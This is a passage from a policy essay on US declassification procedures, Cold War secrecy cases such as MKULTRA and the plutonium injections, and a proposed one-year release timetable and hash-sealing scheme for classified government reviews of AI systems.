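The official who classified a document can release it early, and so can a successor or a superior with the same authority. The director of national intelligence can release information about intelligence activities after consulting the agency it came from. In exceptional cases an agency head may decide that the public interest outweighs the harm, but this provision gives nobody a right to challenge a refusal in court. Congress can also order a release by law, as it did for information about the September 11 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025).

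Presidents have the most freedom to declassify. Trump said that one official could declassify "whatever" he wanted, and a former official warned that careless releases could expose hacking tools and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). Such discretion would also let an administration publish the AI reviews that approved its projects and keep the critical ones secret. A fixed timetable would apply to both kinds of review.

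Members of the public can ask an agency to review a particular document and, if it refuses or does not answer, appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. The panel also approves exemptions, and only the president can overrule it. In August 2026 it had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). In fiscal year 2024 the panel issued 14 decisions, closed another 44 appeals that were invalid or withdrawn, and received 34 new ones, according to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). At that pace the backlog would shrink by 24 appeals a year and take about 50 years to clear.

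Appeal 2014-030, one of the 14, concerned documents about American involvement in Laos in 1961. Agencies had kept every page secret until the panel released them all, more than sixty years after the events.

The panel cannot begin some appeals because agencies have not sent it the records. In 2024 it was still waiting for records in 400 appeals, a few of them dating from 2011, according to LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024). Under the new procedures from ISOO (2026), the panel can return an appeal to an agency that missed its one-year deadline, and the agency then gets another year. Agencies must also apply each ruling to similar information, which could settle many appeals at once.

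The government is slow to declassify even famous records. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, spent nearly two decades asking for records of the 9/11 Commission, and few people would campaign that long for the minutes of an AI review. The records included a 7,000-word summary of what presidents' intelligence briefings contained about al-Qaeda before the attacks. The board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) notes that the Commission itself had wanted them public. The board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) reports that the government released the summary and several interviews on the 25th anniversary of the attacks, after the board wrote to the president and the National Security Council told the appeals panel to act.

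### Four delays

The Cold War cases show what a long delay costs. The delays below run from the event to the first broad public account, in whole years:

| Case | Event | Public account | Delay | Who could still be helped or held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium injections | April 1945 | Late 1993 | 48 years | Mostly families, since a patient aged 40 in 1945 would have been 88. Oppenheimer had been dead for 26 years |
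| Wilson memorandum on consent | February 1953 | August 1975 | 22 years | Many test subjects, since a soldier aged 20 in 1953 was 42. The Army had suspended its human tests a month earlier |
| MKULTRA | April 1953 | 1975 | 22 years | Olson's family could learn about the LSD, and Helms and Gottlieb could testify. The CIA had destroyed the files it needed to find most other victims |
| Ronald Maddison's death | May 1953 | November 2004 | 51 years | His family, who reached a settlement. Prosecutors thought the evidence too weak to charge anyone |

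Other starting and ending points would give different figures. A researcher who knew what to ask for could have obtained the plutonium report in 1971, after 26 years.

Today's 25-year rule would have shortened only two of these delays. Without exemptions, it would have opened the plutonium records at the end of 1970 and, if Britain had had such a rule, the Maddison records at the end of 1978. The other two cases became public three years before the rule would have applied.

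A ten-year limit would have made more difference, because it would have released the Pentagon's 1953 consent policy in 1963. The CIA still had its MKULTRA files then, and Edgewood's researchers kept testing chemicals on soldiers for another twelve years. Those soldiers could have read the policy before they volunteered.

ACHRE found that even when officials had a good reason for secrecy, they often gave too little thought to when the information would stop being sensitive. Shortly before the AEC took over the nuclear program, the Tolman Committee, which advised on what the wartime bomb project could release, had told officials that the country's long-run interest lay in disclosing what it had to keep secret for the moment. The committee thought of the long run as years rather than decades.

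The present order partly follows this advice by requiring officials to set an expiry date when they classify information, but they do not always do so properly. In 2024 ISOO examined nine of the guides that staff use to classify information. Eight had defects, including one that did not properly specify dates or events for declassification.

### A shorter timetable for AI reviews

An AI review can be out of date within months, so its timetable should be much shorter. It should also treat the parts of a review differently, because a verdict usually becomes safe to publish long before the method does. The periods below are a proposal, tested on two cases:

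| Part of the review | Normal release | A model replaced within a year | A weapons finding that stays dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| That it took place, and who did it | At once | Released | Released, without naming the model if necessary |
| Verdict, conditions and any dissent | After one year | Released on time | Released in general terms |
| Methods and detailed results | When harmless, with a check every two years | Released once newer models no longer share the weakness | Possibly never |

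In the first case, suppose reviewers finish in January 2027 and approve a target-recognition model only on condition that a person confirms every target, because the model makes too many mistakes in fog. The agency replaces the model in October. Under the proposal, the public learns of the conditional approval in January 2028. The official who accepted the condition is probably still in government, and investigators can ask for the logs to see whether anyone followed it. The usual ten-year date would delay disclosure until 2037, when the reviewed model would be twelve generations old if the agency replaced its model every ten months.

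The agency may object that the new model also fails in fog and that an enemy could exploit this. That would justify withholding the fog results, but the published condition does not mention fog.

In the second case, a team finds that a commercial model can supply a missing step in making a nerve agent. The step will be as dangerous in 2052 as it is today, so releasing everything on a fixed date would be reckless. The classification order already exempts information that would help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and it lets key design concepts stay secret beyond 50 years. But officials can tell the public that a model failed a chemical weapons test and that its developer added safeguards, without revealing the step. If anyone can download the model and remove the safeguards, naming it might attract attackers, so officials could ask to withhold the name for longer.

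A president could introduce most of this timetable without Congress, since the order already allows any date up to 25 years. Reviewers would have to write the verdict as a separate document that quotes no classified source, or it would inherit a later date. The year should start when each review ends, so that new records in the same file could not postpone declassification. Only Congress could impose the timetable on reviews that contain nuclear weapons information.

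### Records that survive until release

Records can be released on schedule only if agencies have kept them. ACHRE recommended that agencies keep a permanent notice of every record they destroyed. The Clinton administration called this impractical because agencies routinely destroy enormous numbers of unimportant records. It relied instead on Clinton's 1997 instruction to keep records of classified human experiments permanently.

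Most AI reviews involve no human subjects, so that instruction does not cover them. The 25-year rule may not help either, because it applies only to records that officials consider permanently valuable. An agency can keep other records classified until they are due to be destroyed. If it schedules test logs for destruction after three years, the public may never see them, even though the agency has complied with the order.

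Contractors' records are another weak point. According to the Energy Department's account of federal rules, data that a contractor creates for the government becomes a federal record only if the contractor delivers it or the government has legal control of it. An AI company could run the most important tests on its own computers and send the agency only a summary. The contract should therefore give the agency ownership of the full results.

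Destruction notices would also be more practical for classified AI programs than ACHRE's critics feared. An agency that reviews fifty AI systems a year could easily list which files it destroyed, when, and on whose authority.

### Sealing a report with a hash

Even if an agency keeps a report, someone could rewrite it before release. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, can reveal the change. The widely used method SHA-256 produces 64 letters and digits, however long the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change gives a very different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to recover an unknown long text from its hash, or to write a second text with the same hash.

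Reviewers could use one as follows:

1. They finish the report and sign it.
2. A computer adds a long random number to the file and calculates the hash of the result.
3. They publish the hash that day somewhere the agency cannot change it, such as several newspapers.
4. The agency and its inspector general each keep a copy of the report and the random number.
5. On release, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

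The random number prevents guessing. Suppose the report is a standard form and outsiders know everything in it except an error rate between 0.0 and 100.0 percent. A laptop could hash all 1,001 possible versions in a moment and find the one that matches. With a random number of 256 binary digits in the file, there are too many possibilities to try.

Forgery is just as hard, because someone who wanted to prepare two different reports with the same hash would need roughly 2<sup>128</sup> attempts by the best known general method. A machine that made a billion billion attempts per second would take about 11 trillion years. But mathematicians have broken older hash methods, so if a report might stay sealed for decades, its custodians should publish a new hash using a newer method before the old method becomes unsafe.

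If officials released only part of the report, readers couldn't check it against a single hash of the whole, because recalculating that hash requires the full text. The reviewers should instead hash each section separately, with its own random number. Readers could then check the verdict after a year while the methods stayed sealed, and would know how many sections they had not seen.

A matching hash proves that a report's text has not changed since the hash was published, but not that the report was true. The reviewers may have made mistakes or left out tests that a model failed. An agency could also seal two reports, one favorable and one critical, and later reveal only the one it preferred. To prevent that, it could publish a numbered list of reviews with one set of hashes for each.

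A hash cannot force anyone to release a report, and it cannot restore one that officials have destroyed. If the CIA had published hashes of the MKULTRA files in the 1950s, investigators in 1975 would have known how many documents were missing, but they still could not have read them.

### Renewals, fragments and frankness

Officials may renew the secrecy every year. The appeals panel's record suggests that agencies withhold too much when nobody outside checks. The panel released at least part of 26 of the 33 documents it decided on in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions* gives an older count, in which the panel had released more text in 64 percent of 1,195 documents since 1996. These figures are a good reason not to let a program renew its own secrecy, though they do not show that most secrets are unjustified, because people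 probably appeal the cases they expect to win.

Someone outside the agency, such as ISOO's director, should decide on each renewal, which should last one year and require written reasons. If the agency misses the deadline, the verdict should be released. The order already has a similar rule for old records in which several agencies have an interest. An agency that takes more than a year to answer the National Declassification Center loses its claim to keep its part secret.

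Even a lenient official would make some difference. If the official approved 90 percent of renewals each year, about 35 percent of the verdicts would still be secret after ten renewals. With a 99 percent approval rate, about 90 percent would still be secret. The government should therefore publish the approval rate, which would show whether renewal had become a formality.

An enemy might also combine harmless releases. Suppose the published list shows that two specialists in underwater sound reviewed a system in March, and a budget document shows that the Navy bought new computers for one base in April. Together these might reveal where the Navy is using AI to track submarines. The order allows officials to classify a collection of harmless facts, but only if together they reveal something worth protecting that none reveals alone. An agency that wants a delay on these grounds should have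 to say which facts an enemy would combine and what the enemy would learn. Often a small change would be enough, such as naming the organization that did the review instead of the two specialists, or publishing a whole year's reviews together.

The effect on reviewers' frankness is harder to predict. A reviewer who expects publication within a year may soften a criticism to avoid a public quarrel, or may refuse to sign a weak approval that colleagues will soon read. No one has tried this timetable on secret AI reviews, so there is no direct evidence of which would be more common. Who said what in the meetings would stay private, and the minutes could remain closed for the usual ten years.

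Reviewers who expect publication might also avoid writing things down. But the CIA officers who ran MKULTRA kept few records even though they had no reason to expect publication, so prolonged secrecy doesn't guarantee complete records. It would be safer to specify what every review must record, including the tests the model failed and the reasons for the verdict, and to invalidate any approval without those records.
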